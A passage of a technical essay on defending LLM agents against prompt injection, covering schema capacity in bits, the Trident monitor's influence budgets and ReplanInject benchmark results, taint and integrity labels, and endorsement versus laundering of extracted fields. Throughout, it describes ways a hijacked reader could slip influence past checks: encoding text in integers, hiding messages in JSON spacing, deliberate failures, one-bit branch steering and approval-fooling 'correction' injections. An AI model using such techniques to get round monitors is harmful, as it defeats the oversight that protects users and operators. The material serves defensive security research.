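| order | 4 | 2.00 |
| reason | 4 | 2.00 |
| amount | 501 | 8.97 |
| eligible | 2 | 1.00 |
| all four | 16,032 | 13.97 |

Ten emails therefore have a capacity of about 140 bits, far less than the 8,000 bits in the raw text of one 1,000-character email, at eight bits per character.

### Capacity and contamination

Taint analysis, a standard way of tracking untrusted data, shows only whether untrusted input affected an output, so it gives the same result for a yes/no answer and a page of text. In *Measuring channel capacity to distinguish undue influence* (2009), Newsome, McCamant and Song measured the amount of influence instead. They defined it as the logarithm of the number of outputs the attacker could produce, and built a tool that analyses a real program as it runs.

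Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity* (2010), define a more general measure, contamination. It is the amount that someone who sees a program's trusted inputs and outputs can learn about its untrusted inputs:

$$C = I(U_{\text{in}};\, T_{\text{out}} \mid T_{\text{in}})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In the shop, $U_{\text{in}}$ is the customer's email, $T_{\text{in}}$ is the shop's own instructions and records, and $T_{\text{out}}$ is the set of fields. The formula comes from confidentiality research, where it measures how much a program's public output reveals about a secret input. Clarkson and Schneider replaced "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted".

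Contamination depends on which emails arrive and how often. Capacity is the highest value it can reach, whatever the attacker sends. For a program with no randomness, that maximum is the logarithm of the number of outputs the program can reach, and *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this count to a typed boundary around an agent. A language model does behave randomly, but randomness cannot raise the limit. If $X$ is the email and $T$ is a set of fields with $n$ possible values, then

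$$I(X;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid X) \le H(T) \le \log_2 n$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The designer can therefore work out the limit from the schema alone, without knowing anything about the model that fills it in.

Better resistance to prompt injection hardly lowers this capacity. Even a reader that ignores injected instructions will report almost any order, reason and amount that a customer's email describes, so the customer can select most of the 16,032 combinations by choosing what to write. Capacity also counts influence the shop wants to allow, such as a customer with a broken lamp changing the fields.

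Contamination doesn't always add up over repeated runs. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a program reveals chosen bits of a fixed untrusted number. If one run reveals the last bit, and the next reveals the last bit and one other, the total is two bits, not three. A customer who writes ten emails makes a fresh choice each time, so the shop should plan for the full 140 bits.

Clarkson and Schneider also define suppression, the amount of information lost about the correct output. A program that outputs a trusted value with an attacker's note beside it has contamination but no suppression, because a reader can ignore the note. A program that replaces "changed mind" with "damaged" has both. Suppression is closer to what the shop fears, but measuring it requires a definition of the correct output. If the correct output is whatever the email states, a false claim in the email causes no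 suppression, and if it is what actually happened to the lamp, the shop has nothing to compare the field with.

The shop's software can lower the capacity further after the fields arrive. In the short refund program described earlier, a "no" always leads to a refusal, whatever the reason and amount. For each of the 4 orders, the program can refuse the refund, pass the case to an employee, or pay one of 501 amounts. That makes 2,012 possible actions (4 × 503), or 11 bits. If the payment software takes the amount from the shop's price list and ignores the amount field, 12 actions remain, or 3.6 bits. This calculation works only because a fixed program reads the fields. A language model in its place could respond differently to each of the 16,032 combinations of field values.

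### Why a number's range matters more than its type

An integer can carry text, because computers store text as numbers. A single 64-bit integer has room for eight characters, enough for a short command. Jacob and colleagues allow integers through because, they argue, a command needs some free text and a number has none. Their list of permitted types sets no range, and JSON doesn't limit the length of an integer. Each decimal digit adds 3.3 bits, so a field that accepts 100 digits has room for 41 characters. Some structured-output features don't support numerical limits, as Google Cloud documents for Claude. This affects how much text an integer can carry as well as the size of a refund.

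Jacob and colleagues built three typed agents that use the same few types but differ widely in capacity. In the shopping agent, a score from 0 to 10 carries 3.5 bits, and each review can contribute at most 7 bits. In the bug-fixing agent's report, a code region consists of a file, two line numbers and one of eight roles. For a project with 1,000 files of 1,000 lines each, a region has about 4 billion possible values, or 32 bits. A report with ten regions, a category and a repair size carries about 326 bits, more than 20 times as much as the refund schema. Jacob and colleagues recommend a small limit on list length to prevent what they call decoding attacks.

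There is little evidence on whether a privileged agent would decode such numbers unprompted and obey the result. *À la recherche du sens perdu* (2025) examined how models treat phrases encoded in the bytes of characters that look meaningless to people. It gives reason to be wary of strings that seem harmless, but an integer field would reject those strings.

A number might also sway a model without encoding any text. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) used a system prompt to tell a small Llama model that it loved a certain number, then measured the probability of each answer to a question about its favourite animal. The experiments built on earlier work that had paired 087 with owls and 747 with eagles. For owls, eagles, wolves and several other animals, the link appeared only after the model was trained to follow instructions. For elephants, cats, dolphins and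 dogs, there was no link before or after that training. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) tests larger Llama models with similar prompts that also tell the model to fill its answers with love for the number. These tests provide little evidence about typed fields, because a shop would not put a refund amount in a system prompt and tell the model to love it.

*Model Hypnosis* (2026) is more worrying for designers who rely on fixed lists. One of its prompts asks the model to consider ten different animals from a list of 200, then asks whether it prefers the number 5 or 7. The paper reports that choosing the items gives strong control over unrelated answers like this one. No animal on the list is objectionable by itself, but there are about $2^{76}$ ways to fill the ten places. If the same method works on an agent's decisions, a designer can't make a list safe by checking each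 option separately, because the influence comes from the combination. The refund schema, with 14 bits, gives an attacker far fewer combinations to search. A preference between two numbers is also much easier to influence than a decision governed by the shop's instructions.

### Length, order, missing fields and failure

The count of 16,032 assumes that the privileged agent sees exactly four values, but software often reveals more.

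If every field is optional, "missing" becomes an extra value for each one, and the count rises to 5 × 5 × 502 × 3 = 37,650, or 15.2 bits. A list of exactly ten yes/no answers has 1,024 possible values, but a list of up to ten has 2,047 because its length can also vary. The sequence of a list can carry information even when its contents are fixed. Four orders can come back in 24 sequences, which adds 4.6 bits.

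Success and failure signals also let influence through. Suppose the reader gets three attempts to produce valid fields, and the privileged agent can see how many it used. A hijacked reader can fail on purpose, so the number of outcomes rises to 3 × 16,032 + 1 = 48,097, or 15.6 bits. If the payment tool later rejects a refund because of a value in the email, the privileged agent can infer something about that value from the rejection, even when the value is sealed.

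The formatting of the output can carry much more information than any of these. JSON allows fields in any order and any number of spaces between them. If software checks the output and then forwards the original text, it passes those choices on, and a hijacked reader could hide a long message in the spacing. The shop can prevent this by reading the values into variables and writing them out again in one fixed format.

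A small bit count can also be correct but cover only part of what gets through. *ChannelGuard* (2026) describes a filter between agents that passes, compresses or blocks each message. The paper proves that the filter's decision reveals at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, about the message. It notes that this limit does not cover the compressed text, which also goes to the next agent and can carry more.

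### How Trident charges for each answer

A designer can calculate the capacity of a fixed schema in advance, but an agent that writes its own questions can keep asking. Nikolić and colleagues allow at most five questions of ten options each per hidden element, which comes to 16.6 bits. *Trident* (2026) describes a system that keeps a running total for the whole task and stops the agent from learning more when the total reaches a limit.

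Trident adds a policy model to the privileged agent and the quarantined model. The policy model writes the rules for the task from the user's request, the tool descriptions and a root policy that an administrator wrote beforehand. It never sees untrusted text or the privileged agent's proposals, so an attacker can't manipulate it into writing a looser rule. An ordinary program, the reference monitor, checks the output of all three models.

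In the paper's main example, a user's manager, Jane, forwards a caterer's email with an invoice and some requests. The user asks the agent to deal with them and pay from the team's account. The agent cannot plan this in advance because what it has to do depends on the email.

1. The policy model writes rules that allow one payment of up to $5,000 to a vendor on file, and messages to Jane and that vendor. The rules leave the vendor's account blank.
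2. The privileged agent fetches the email and receives only a name for it.
3. The privileged agent sends the quarantined model a form. The form asks whether the email contains an invoice and which of three vendors on file sent it. It also asks for the amount and a draft reply, both of which stay sealed.
4. The monitor charges 1 bit for the yes/no answer and 1.58 bits for the choice of vendor, then shows both answers to the privileged agent.
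5. The privileged agent looks up the vendor in the company's records. The monitor copies the account from that record into the payment rule.
6. The privileged agent proposes the payment with the sealed amount, and the monitor checks it against the rules.

If the email contains an injected request to use a different bank account, the monitor rejects it because the account did not come from the vendor's record.

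The privileged agent can ask for several kinds of answer.

| Request | What the privileged agent sees | Charge in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Check a fact | yes or no | 1 |
| Classify into $k$ categories | one category | $\log_2 k$ |
| Select from $n$ candidates | one candidate or none | $\log_2(n+1)$ |
| Count up to $N$ | a whole number from 0 to $N$ | $\log_2(N+1)$ |
| Extract a value or write text | only a name for the sealed value | 0 |

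These charges count against an influence budget, $\beta$. Each success or failure signal uses one bit of a separate feedback budget, $\sigma$, unless the result follows from information the privileged agent already has. The administrator sets both budgets before the task starts. The monitor also charges for list lengths, order and missing fields, or else hides them. It bases each charge on the number of possible answers, because a charge that varied with the answer returned would itself reveal information. If the budget is too small for a reply, the monitor returns a standard notice instead.

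Trident uses labels to control which values may go into a tool's arguments, and budgets to control what the privileged agent learns. Labels alone would not suit an agent that replans after each answer. A label marking a value as untrusted would have to spread to every decision the value influenced, and because the agent bases all its later decisions on earlier ones, everything it did would be untrusted after a few steps.

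### What the budgets guarantee

The theorem in *Trident* concerns the observable trace of a run, which consists of the privileged agent's proposals, the replies it receives and the tool calls that the monitor carries out. For fixed trusted inputs, fixed random choices by the models and fixed decisions by the user, everything an attacker could write leads to at most

$$\left\lfloor 2^{\beta+\sigma} \right\rfloor$$

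different traces. With both budgets at zero, nothing the attacker writes can change the trace.

The proof treats a task as a tree that branches whenever the monitor gives a reply. If a reply has $d$ possible values, the monitor charges $c \ge \log_2 d$ bits, so $d \le 2^c$. Suppose $r$ bits remained before the reply. Each branch then has $r - c$ bits left. If each branch leads to at most $2^{r-c}$ complete runs, all of them together lead to at most

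$$d \cdot 2^{r-c} \le 2^c \cdot 2^{r-c} = 2^r$$

The theorem follows by working back from the ends of the tree to its start, where $\beta + \sigma$ bits remain. It holds even when later questions depend on earlier answers. The researchers used the proof checker Lean to prove both the theorem and the guarantee that every executed call passes the root policy.

With budgets of 3 and 2 bits, the limit in the caterer example is $2^5 = 32$ traces, but the paper counts only 10. The total is 10 if the agent proposes a payment only when the form reports an invoice. The form can fail (1 trace), report no invoice and one of three vendors (3), or report an invoice from one of the three, after which the payment succeeds or fails (6).

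The guarantee holds even if the models misbehave, but it depends on assumptions about the rest of the system. The privileged agent must have no other source of information, such as the time a hidden step took or the number of tokens it used. Each tool's declaration must accurately list the data the tool reads and changes. If a search tool's declaration omitted the fact that an email's text affects its results, the monitor would show those results without counting their influence. The user and the approval screen must also be trustworthy, and tool calls must run one at a time and finish successfully once the monitor allows them. Real payment services sometimes fail halfway, so a developer would have to include those failures in the accounting.

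Several agents can share one pair of budgets, so splitting a task among them doesn't give the attacker more influence. But each pair covers only one task, so if the shop treats each email as a new task, ten emails get ten pairs. This matters less if each task starts with a fresh privileged agent, because the agent can't combine answers from different emails into a longer message, though the shop would still carry out all ten decisions.

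### Results on ReplanInject

In most existing tests, an agent can complete the user's task without letting the poisoned text affect its plan. *Trident* introduces ReplanInject to test the opposite case. In 43 of its 45 tasks, which cover banking, office work, Slack and travel, the untrusted content determines part of the plan. In 22 of those 43, the user names the action and the content settles a condition or a choice. In 18, the content determines which actions to take, as in the caterer example. In the other 3, the user just points the agent to a source, for example by asking it to carry out whatever an email requests.

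Each task has two possible goals for the attacker and four styles of injection, which makes 360 attacked runs. The researchers repeated the set three times with each of four models. They avoided the newest models, which resist this kind of injection so well that testing them would show little about the defence.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Trident with every request approved | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Trident |
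|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.1% | 4.1% | 20.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9% | 3.4% | 58.9% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.5% | 4.8% | 23.3% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.0% | 3.9% | 68.1% | 74.2% |

Trident asks the user to approve a call that the root policy permits but the task's own rules do not. The attack rates in the table assume a user who approves everything. With an ideal user, who rejects every request that shows the attacker's call, no attack on ReplanInject succeeded. Real users fall between the two. If a user wrongly approved one in ten of those requests, the researchers estimate that at most 0.6% of attacks would succeed. Trident made about one request per attacked run, and fewer than 9% of the requests showed the attacker's call, so a user in the habit of approving ordinary requests might well fail to notice one that did.

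The sealing worked as intended. An undefended agent typically read about 376 to 400 of the injected text's 428 characters. Trident's privileged agent never received a piece of that text longer than 46 characters, and every piece of 24 or more characters also appeared in a run without an attack or in the agent's own proposals.

By comparison, CaMeL and the system by Costa and colleagues let through almost no attacks, but with GPT-4.1 they completed only 7.4% and 4.4% of the tasks, even when they weren't under attack. Trident's advantage shrinks when other systems can also ask for approval. In that mode, the system by Costa and colleagues completed 75.2% of attacked runs with Sonnet 4.5, more than Trident did, although its planner often read free text from untrusted sources.

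Trident did worst where the content determined the actions. It completed between 22.0% and 41.4% of attacked runs on the 18 tasks like the caterer example. Those tasks and the 3 that say only where to look accounted for 148 of its 175 successful attacks. Such tasks are hard for any defence, because the attacker's request looks like one more item on the list the user asked the agent to work through. Of the 48 failed runs that the researchers read, only one failed because the agent needed words that Trident had sealed. In 27, the privileged agent chose the wrong record, value or tool.

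They also tested attacks designed against the defence, using GPT-4.1 and approving every request. An automated search through attack templates succeeded 6.3% of the time, about the same as the strongest of the four standard attack styles. An attack meant to flood the user with approval requests did not increase the number of requests. The most successful attack presented the attacker's value as a correction to something the user had asked for, and it worked 10.0% of the time. Every successful attack needed approval for a request that showed the attacker's call, so an ideal user would have stopped them all. That assumption is weakest for the correction attack, because the user expects to approve a payment and has to notice that one detail is wrong.

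### Budgets that never ran out

The researchers set both budgets so high that no run reached them, and they attribute the results to the sealing, the policies and the user's review. The experiment therefore shows that the rest of the design works, but it did not test whether limiting the number of bits stops attacks.

It does show how many bits the tasks need. Depending on the model, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback. Budgets of that size would allow an attacker between $2^{24}$ and $2^{36}$ traces, or about 17 million to 69 billion. Most of those traces are probably harmless variations, but a limit that large offers little reassurance.

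To estimate the effect of tighter budgets, the researchers rescored the recorded runs, counting any that exceeded a cap as failed. With GPT-4.1, a cap of 32 bits on each budget reduced task completion from 54.2% to 49.0% and attack success from 4.1% to 3.1%. With the other models, it reduced attack success to between 0.5% and 1.8%, but completion fell by 8 to 15 percentage points. The privileged agent can see its remaining budget, so with a real cap it might have asked fewer questions and completed more tasks than these estimates show.

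They also tried a more practical method, setting each budget high enough for 95% of the successful runs without an attack. The resulting budgets were 39 to 88 bits for influence and 10 to 23 bits for feedback, and they reduced attack success by only 0.5 to 1.4 points. This suggests that attacked runs don't use many more bits than ordinary ones, so a budget large enough for ordinary runs also allows most successful attacks.

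### Why bits do not measure harm

Capacity counts the outcomes an attacker can choose among, and the damage depends on the worst of them. If $Y$ is the set of possible outcomes and $\ell(y)$ is the loss from outcome $y$, the two quantities are

$$\text{capacity} = \log_2 |Y| \qquad \text{worst loss} = \max_{y \in Y} \ell(y)$$

A field's capacity and the loss it can cause can change independently. If the shop let its agent refund cents as well as whole dollars, the amount field would have 50,001 possible values and its capacity would rise from 9.0 to 15.6 bits, but the largest possible refund would still be $500. If the shop started selling $5,000 sofas and let the agent refund them at list price, the "eligible" field would still carry one bit, but a false "yes" could cost ten times as much.

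Clarkson and Schneider state that contamination measures how much untrusted information an output contains, not how that information is used. *Trident* likewise acknowledges that one bit can select a harmful action if the policy permits it (branch steering).

One of Trident's recorded runs shows that the number of bits Trident charges has little to do with the stakes. A user asked the agent to compare two suppliers' offers and pay for the cheapest one that could arrive by 10 October. One offer cost 74.20 and would arrive in time, and the other cost 51.00 and would arrive four days late. The agent asked whether each offer could meet the deadline, at one bit per answer. Those two answers decided which supplier got paid, so a false "yes" about the late offer would have sent the payment to the wrong supplier. The largest charge in the run, 6 bits, was for the number of records in the payment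 tool's reply, which arrived after the payment.

Sealed values add 0 bits to the measured influence. In the caterer example, the amount goes from the email into the payment without the privileged agent seeing it, so the monitor treats two runs that pay $50 and $5,000 as the same trace. An attacker who changes the invoice total therefore uses none of the influence budget, and only the policy's $5,000 cap limits the loss. In the refund agent, sealing the amount would remove 9 of the schema's 14 bits, but the customer could ask for too much just as easily.

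The benchmark provides little evidence about attacks that need only a bit or two. An attack on ReplanInject had to cause a tool call that the user had not intended to permit, so a false answer that made the agent choose badly among permitted actions did not count. Of the 90 attacker goals, 74 involved a value that the attacker supplied, such as an account. The other 16, such as deleting one of the user's own files, needed no such value and succeeded in 0.9% of runs when the user approved everything.

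Capacity is a better guide when an attack needs information that the system doesn't already have. A 16-digit card number can take up to 53 bits, so an attacker can't fit one into the 14 bits of a refund form, and an instruction of any real length needs even more. A tight schema blocks these attacks whatever the models do. But a customer who wants a refund for an intact lamp doesn't need to send any new information, because the order, the payment tool and the customer's own card are already in the system. The customer only has to select them.

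A dollar limit would work better against that attack. The shop could let the agent refund at most $100 per customer per month and send anything beyond that to the employee. Trident's policies can count calls and compare amounts with earlier ones, but only within a single task, so the shop would have to keep the monthly total in its payment software. A customer could then send ten emails, which together allow 140 bits of choice, and still get no more than $100 without a person looking at the claim.

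## When taint tracking lets untrusted data become trusted

A monthly refund limit works whether or not a claim is honest. A more ambitious approach puts an integrity label, or taint, on every value to record whether untrusted data influenced it, and blocks payments that depend on untrusted values. Researchers worked out the rules for these labels in the 1970s. Under those rules, every field in the refund schema is untrusted because a model filled it in from a customer's email.

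An agent that pays refunds based on those fields must therefore treat an untrusted value as trusted at some point. This is endorsement if someone decides to do it for a stated purpose, and laundering if it happens only because a model has turned the email into tidy fields.

### Biba's rules and Denning's lattice

Biba's model gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level. In its strict version, a program may not read data below its own level or change data above it. The first rule keeps untrusted data out of trusted programs, and the second stops untrusted programs from overwriting trusted data. Under these rules, the privileged agent couldn't read the extracted fields at all.

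The low-water-mark version lets a program read anything, but the program's trust level drops to that of the least trusted data it has read. The refund agent could read "damaged" but would then no longer be able to call the refund tool. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies this version to AI agents and allows data to regain trust only if a trusted channel endorses it.

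The ring version of Biba's model lets a program keep its integrity level whatever it reads, and leaves the program to check the data itself. A refund agent that reads the extracted fields and keeps access to its tools works the same way, but it can't check the fields because it never sees the email.

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out which label a value should get when a program combines data from several sources. The paper is mainly about secrets, but the same mathematics works for integrity. The labels form a lattice, which means that any two labels have a single least restrictive label that data from both may carry. When the labels are levels of trust on one scale, a result is no more trusted than its least trusted input:

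$$\text{trust}(f(a_1, \dots, a_n)) = \min\big(\text{trust}(a_1), \dots, \text{trust}(a_n)\big)$$

Denning justifies the rule by consistency. If a program may store $a + b$ somewhere, it must also be allowed to store $a$ there, since $b$ could be zero. Without the rule, the shop's software could add a trusted fee of $0 to a customer's claim of $500 and get $500 marked as trusted.

The function $f$ can be a language model. The quarantined model receives the shop's instructions and schema, which are trusted, and the email, which is not, so all its output is untrusted. A field's type doesn't change this, because the rule depends only on the inputs. An ordinary program that reads a price list and an email can track and label them separately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that this is hard with a language model, which mixes all its inputs.

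### An untrusted choice between trusted constants

Applying the rule is harder when a value influences a result without becoming part of it. Consider four lines from the refund program:

```
if eligible:
    action = "pay"
else:
    action = "refuse"
```

The `eligible` value comes from the quarantined model and is untrusted. The constants "pay" and "refuse" are trusted because the shop's programmer wrote them. `eligible` influences `action` through an implicit flow, as in branch steering. Denning contrasts this with an explicit flow, in which a program copies or calculates one value from another. Here `action` also receives an explicit flow from one of the two constants.

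Software that tracks only explicit flows marks `action` as trusted because "pay" came from the shop's own code, even though whoever controls `eligible` chooses the action.

The same thing happens with an enum. The designer wrote all four permitted reasons, so a tracker that follows only explicit flows can justifiably mark "damaged" as trusted even when an attacker chose it.

To catch implicit flows, the software can also label the program's current position. Denning describes a machine designed by Fenton that does this:

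1. When the program enters a branch, the machine saves the current position's label and combines it with the label of the branch's condition.
2. Inside the branch, the machine includes the position's label whenever it checks an assignment.
3. When the program leaves the branch, the machine restores the saved label.

If $c_1, \dots, c_k$ are the conditions around an assignment, the rule becomes

$$\text{trust}(b) = \min\big(\text{trust}(a_1), \dots, \text{trust}(a_n), \text{trust}(c_1), \dots, \text{trust}(c_k)\big)$$

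In the four-line program, `action` is now untrusted whichever branch runs.

Fenton's machine gives each variable a fixed label and blocks assignments that would violate it. Many systems instead update a variable's label as the program runs, and these can miss the influence of a branch that didn't run. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found this gap in CaMeL with a program that leaks whether an account balance is above a threshold. The same trick works for integrity:

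```
pay = True
refuse = True
if eligible:
    refuse = False
if refuse:
    pay = False
```

Suppose the software changes a label only when an assignment runs.

| Step | `eligible` is true | `eligible` is false |
|---|---|---|
| First `if` | runs, so `refuse` becomes false and untrusted | does not run, so `refuse` stays true and trusted |
| Second `if` | does not run, so `pay` stays true and trusted | runs on a trusted condition, so `pay` becomes false and trusted |

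At the end, `pay` always equals `eligible`, but the software marks it as trusted both times. Denning's rule prevents this by updating the label of every variable that any branch could change, even if that branch doesn't run.

An interpreter can apply this rule to a written program because it can inspect both branches. But when a language model reads a field and decides what to do next, the interpreter has no list of what the model would have done with a different value, so the safe course is to treat everything the model does afterwards as untrusted.

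### Label creep

Tracking both kinds of flow therefore tends to spread the untrusted label until it covers nearly everything, a problem called label creep. Suppose the refund agent reads one reason field. Its next tool call is untrusted, and so is the entry that call writes to the customer's account history. An agent that reads the history next month becomes untrusted before it opens any email. The shop must then either block almost every payment or ignore the labels.

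Biba's low-water-mark version has the same problem. A program that reads a single item can lose the ability to change data it needs for its work, and only a restart restores its level. Trident's designers turned to budgets for a similar reason. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed in AgentDojo's banking environment, but that figure doesn't show how much of the loss came from label creep.

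Keeping untrusted text in a separate conversation slows the spread of taint. In the programming language that Garby and colleagues designed for agents, a program can copy a conversation, ask about an email in the copy and then discard the copy. The original conversation keeps its trusted label, and only the answer is untrusted. But if the program adds the answer to the original conversation, that conversation becomes untrusted too.

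Perfect tracking would enforce noninterference, which for integrity means that untrusted input has no effect on trusted results. The shop can't run a refund agent under that rule, because customers' requests have to be able to cause refunds. It needs a controlled way to let untrusted data affect trusted results.

### Perl's taint mode

The programming language Perl has a built-in taint mode, which marks command-line arguments, environment variables and file contents as tainted. If a program tries to use tainted data in a command that runs a shell or changes a file, Perl stops it with an error.

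A programmer can remove the taint by matching the data against a pattern and using the part that the pattern captured. The Perl manual's example accepts only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, dots and @ signs. This is fairly safe for shell commands, because characters with a special meaning to the shell don't normally match. But Perl doesn't check whether the pattern is safe, so a pattern that matches anything would also remove the taint. The manual therefore warns programmers not to "blindly untaint anything".

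Perl also lets some influence through without any pattern. The Perl manual says that when a tainted value chooses between two constants in a one-line conditional, the result is untainted. It explains that the line is equivalent to an ordinary `if` statement with two clean assignments, so tainting the result would make no sense. The four-line refund program is such an `if` statement, so Perl would mark its `action` as clean. A bug report, *tainted values in ternary conditional*, notes that the result is tainted if one of the two options is a variable, even a clean one. Perl also doesn't check a tainted string used as the name of the function to call, so an outsider may be able to choose which function runs.

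Filling a schema resembles pattern matching in Perl's taint mode. Both take untrusted text, keep only what fits a set form, and pass on a result that looks clean. The Perl manual calls its method "laundering", although a well-chosen pattern does check the data.

The schema provides weaker evidence about the email than a pattern does. A captured string must occur in the input, whereas a hijacked reader can return 500 for an email that mentions no amount. A pattern can also reject bad input. With constrained decoding, every completed output fits the schema, so fitting the schema is no evidence of what the customer wrote. The schema therefore can't test whether the lamp broke, any more than a pattern that matches anything could. It is still a real check for keeping commands out of the privileged agent's context, much like the manual's pattern for shell commands.

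Perl's mark also doesn't record what the check was for. The name `payroll.db` passes the manual's pattern because it contains no dangerous shell characters, but Perl will then also let the program delete the file of that name. Similarly, a check that makes "damaged" safe to show to a model doesn't make it a safe basis for a payment.

### When a program may raise or lower a label

Later researchers studied which label changes are safe, starting with declassification, the deliberate release of secret data. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced the condition that attackers must not be able to affect what a program releases or whether it releases anything. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, 2006) illustrates this with a program that releases a secret `z` if `x` is true. An attacker who controls `x` decides whether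 the release happens, and one who can copy a different secret into `z` decides what is released. If neither is possible, an attacker who interferes with the program learns no more than one who only watches. A reviewer then needs to examine only what the program releases when nobody interferes with it.

Suppose the refund agent could also email receipts, and the order field could name any order in the shop. A customer could pick a stranger's order and receive that person's name and address. Robust declassification forbids this because the untrusted order field determines which secret is released.

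Limiting the field to the customer's own four orders removes the danger, but the choice among them is still untrusted. To allow such cases, Myers and colleagues add an operation called "endorse", which raises a value's integrity label without changing the value. A programmer who uses it declares that the security policy doesn't depend on which value arrives. In their example, a seller of information lets a buyer choose between two confidential items and doesn't mind which.

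The resulting condition is called qualified robustness. It assumes that an endorsed value could be anything, and requires that the attacker gain no further control over what the program releases. The receipt passes if the shop is happy to send this customer any of the four. Applied to payments, the same idea would require the shop to be equally content with a "yes" or a "no" in the eligible field, which it isn't.

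Myers and colleagues also forbid a program from endorsing anything inside a branch that an attacker controls. Without this rule, the shop's designer could add a "photo checked" field and have the software trust the reason whenever that field contains "yes", but a hijacked reader would fill in both the field and the reason.

Often a value is acceptable only if it passes a test. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) describes a service that must keep new data secret until an embargo ends. The service releases the data if the time of the request is later than the embargo, but the requester supplies that time and can lie about it. The service can fix this by first checking that the stated time is in the past, and endorsing it only if it is. A time that passes both tests lies after the embargo and before the present, so the embargo must be over.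 The added test works because it compares the stated time with the service's own clock, which the attacker doesn't control. Checking only that the value is a valid date would not have prevented the early release.

### Values built from secrets the provider can't see

Endorsement can also go wrong when the untrusted data depends on a secret. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) gives the example of a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but a flaw in the labels lets him submit a bid defined as hers plus one. If the auctioneer endorses this bid as an ordinary offer, Bob wins at the lowest possible price without learning what Alice offered.

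They give the similar example of a password checker, which has to endorse a user's guess before comparing it with the real password. If the labels allow the guess to contain secrets, faulty or malicious code can pass in the password itself as the guess, and someone who doesn't know it can log in.

To prevent this, Cecchetti and colleagues propose transparent endorsement, which forbids a program from endorsing data that the data's provider couldn't read, because the provider may have built it from somebody else's secret. Nonmalleable information flow combines this rule with robust declassification, which lets a program release a secret only if the data influencing the release is trusted enough.

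The refund agent could easily break this condition. Suppose an employee reviews any refund above a secret limit, and the agent's designer puts that limit in the quarantined model's prompt. A customer can write an injection telling the model to claim the largest amount that avoids review. The amount then depends on a secret the customer never saw, just as Bob's bid did. The shop can prevent this by keeping the limit out of the prompt and checking the amount against it in ordinary code.

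Kanniwadi and Myers (2026) prove in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* that if a program passes their checks, an attacker who can interfere with untrusted data at any time is no more powerful than one who can act only where the program declassifies or endorses something. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on those places. They used the proof checker Rocq to prove this for a small programming language. The theorem doesn't cover what happens inside a language model or show that any particular endorsement is wise.

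Reviewers can do this only if the endorsements are visible. Costa and colleagues' looser rule lets Booleans and enums pass, although they left it off in their own evaluation. Garby and colleagues object that when such a value passes, nobody can tell from the run whether the designer intended it or an attacker exploited the exception. Their language has an explicit endorse operation, so each exception appears in the code.

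### Telling endorsement from laundering

These conditions suggest that whether a schema endorses a field or relabels it as trusted without justification depends on who decided to trust the value, on what evidence, and for which use.

The decision to trust a value has to come from a person or fixed code that the attacker can't influence. This rules out the quarantined model, and the privileged agent once it has read the fields. The evidence for the decision has to come from outside the attacker's control, like the clock in the embargo example, unless the shop has decided that any permitted value is acceptable. The decision also has to be limited to a specific use, because a value that is harmless in one place can be harmful in another.

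| Field and use | Who decided | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| order, to look up a price | the shop's code | its records list the order under this customer | endorsement |
| reason, to choose a standard reply | the shop's manager | none needed, since all four replies are harmless | endorsement |
| reason, to pay without asking for the item back | the quarantined model | the customer's email | laundering |
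| eligible, to pay the refund | the quarantined model | the customer's email | laundering |

The reason field appears in two rows because the schema alone can't settle the question. Its type, permitted values and capacity are the same in both.

If the shop's code compares the amount with the price list, it can endorse the amount as an upper limit but not as a debt. The comparison gives the shop good evidence that the customer isn't asking for more than the lamp cost, but no evidence that it owes the customer anything.

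A manager could turn the laundering in the last two rows into endorsement without changing the schema, for example by deciding to accept each customer's word about damage once a year for items up to $30. The shop would still lose $30 on the intact lamp, but it would have chosen to accept that loss because checking every cheap lamp costs more. The rule also works if a customer hijacks the reader, as long as each reader sees only one customer's email, because hijacking gains the customer no more than lying would.

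That decision applies only to small refunds. If the shop's software also uses "damaged" to claim money back from the lamp's manufacturer, that use needs a separate endorsement with better evidence, because nobody at the shop has seen a broken lamp.

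## How agent systems label extracted fields and restrict their use

Once the shop has decided which fields to trust for which uses, its software has to apply those decisions whenever the agent tries to pay. Several research systems do this by labelling values as the agent works. All of them initially treat a field extracted from a customer's email as untrusted, but they differ in which uses of untrusted fields they allow.

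The hijacked email that returns $500 for a $30 lamp makes a good test. Suppose the privileged agent has turned the shop's rules into this program:

```
email = get_email()
order = extract(email, "order")
amount = extract(email, "amount")
eligible = extract(email, "eligible")
if eligible:
    refund(order, amount)
```

Here `extract` sends the email to the quarantined model and returns one typed field.

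### Recording where a value came from

CaMeL's privileged agent writes a program much like this one, in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks which earlier values went into each variable, and attaches tags, called capabilities, that record where a value came from and who may read it. The tag on `amount` therefore still records the customer's email as the source, even though the value is now an integer.

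The tags take effect only when the program calls a tool, because each tool has a policy that can check them. In Willison's example, an agent finds Bob's address in an email and sends him a reminder. The agent may always read the email, but it may send the reminder only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, CaMeL can ask the user to approve the message.

A refund policy modelled on that example would check only where the money goes. Refunds always go to the card on file, so the policy would allow the $500 refund. To stop it, the shop would have to write a policy that also restricts where the amount may come from.

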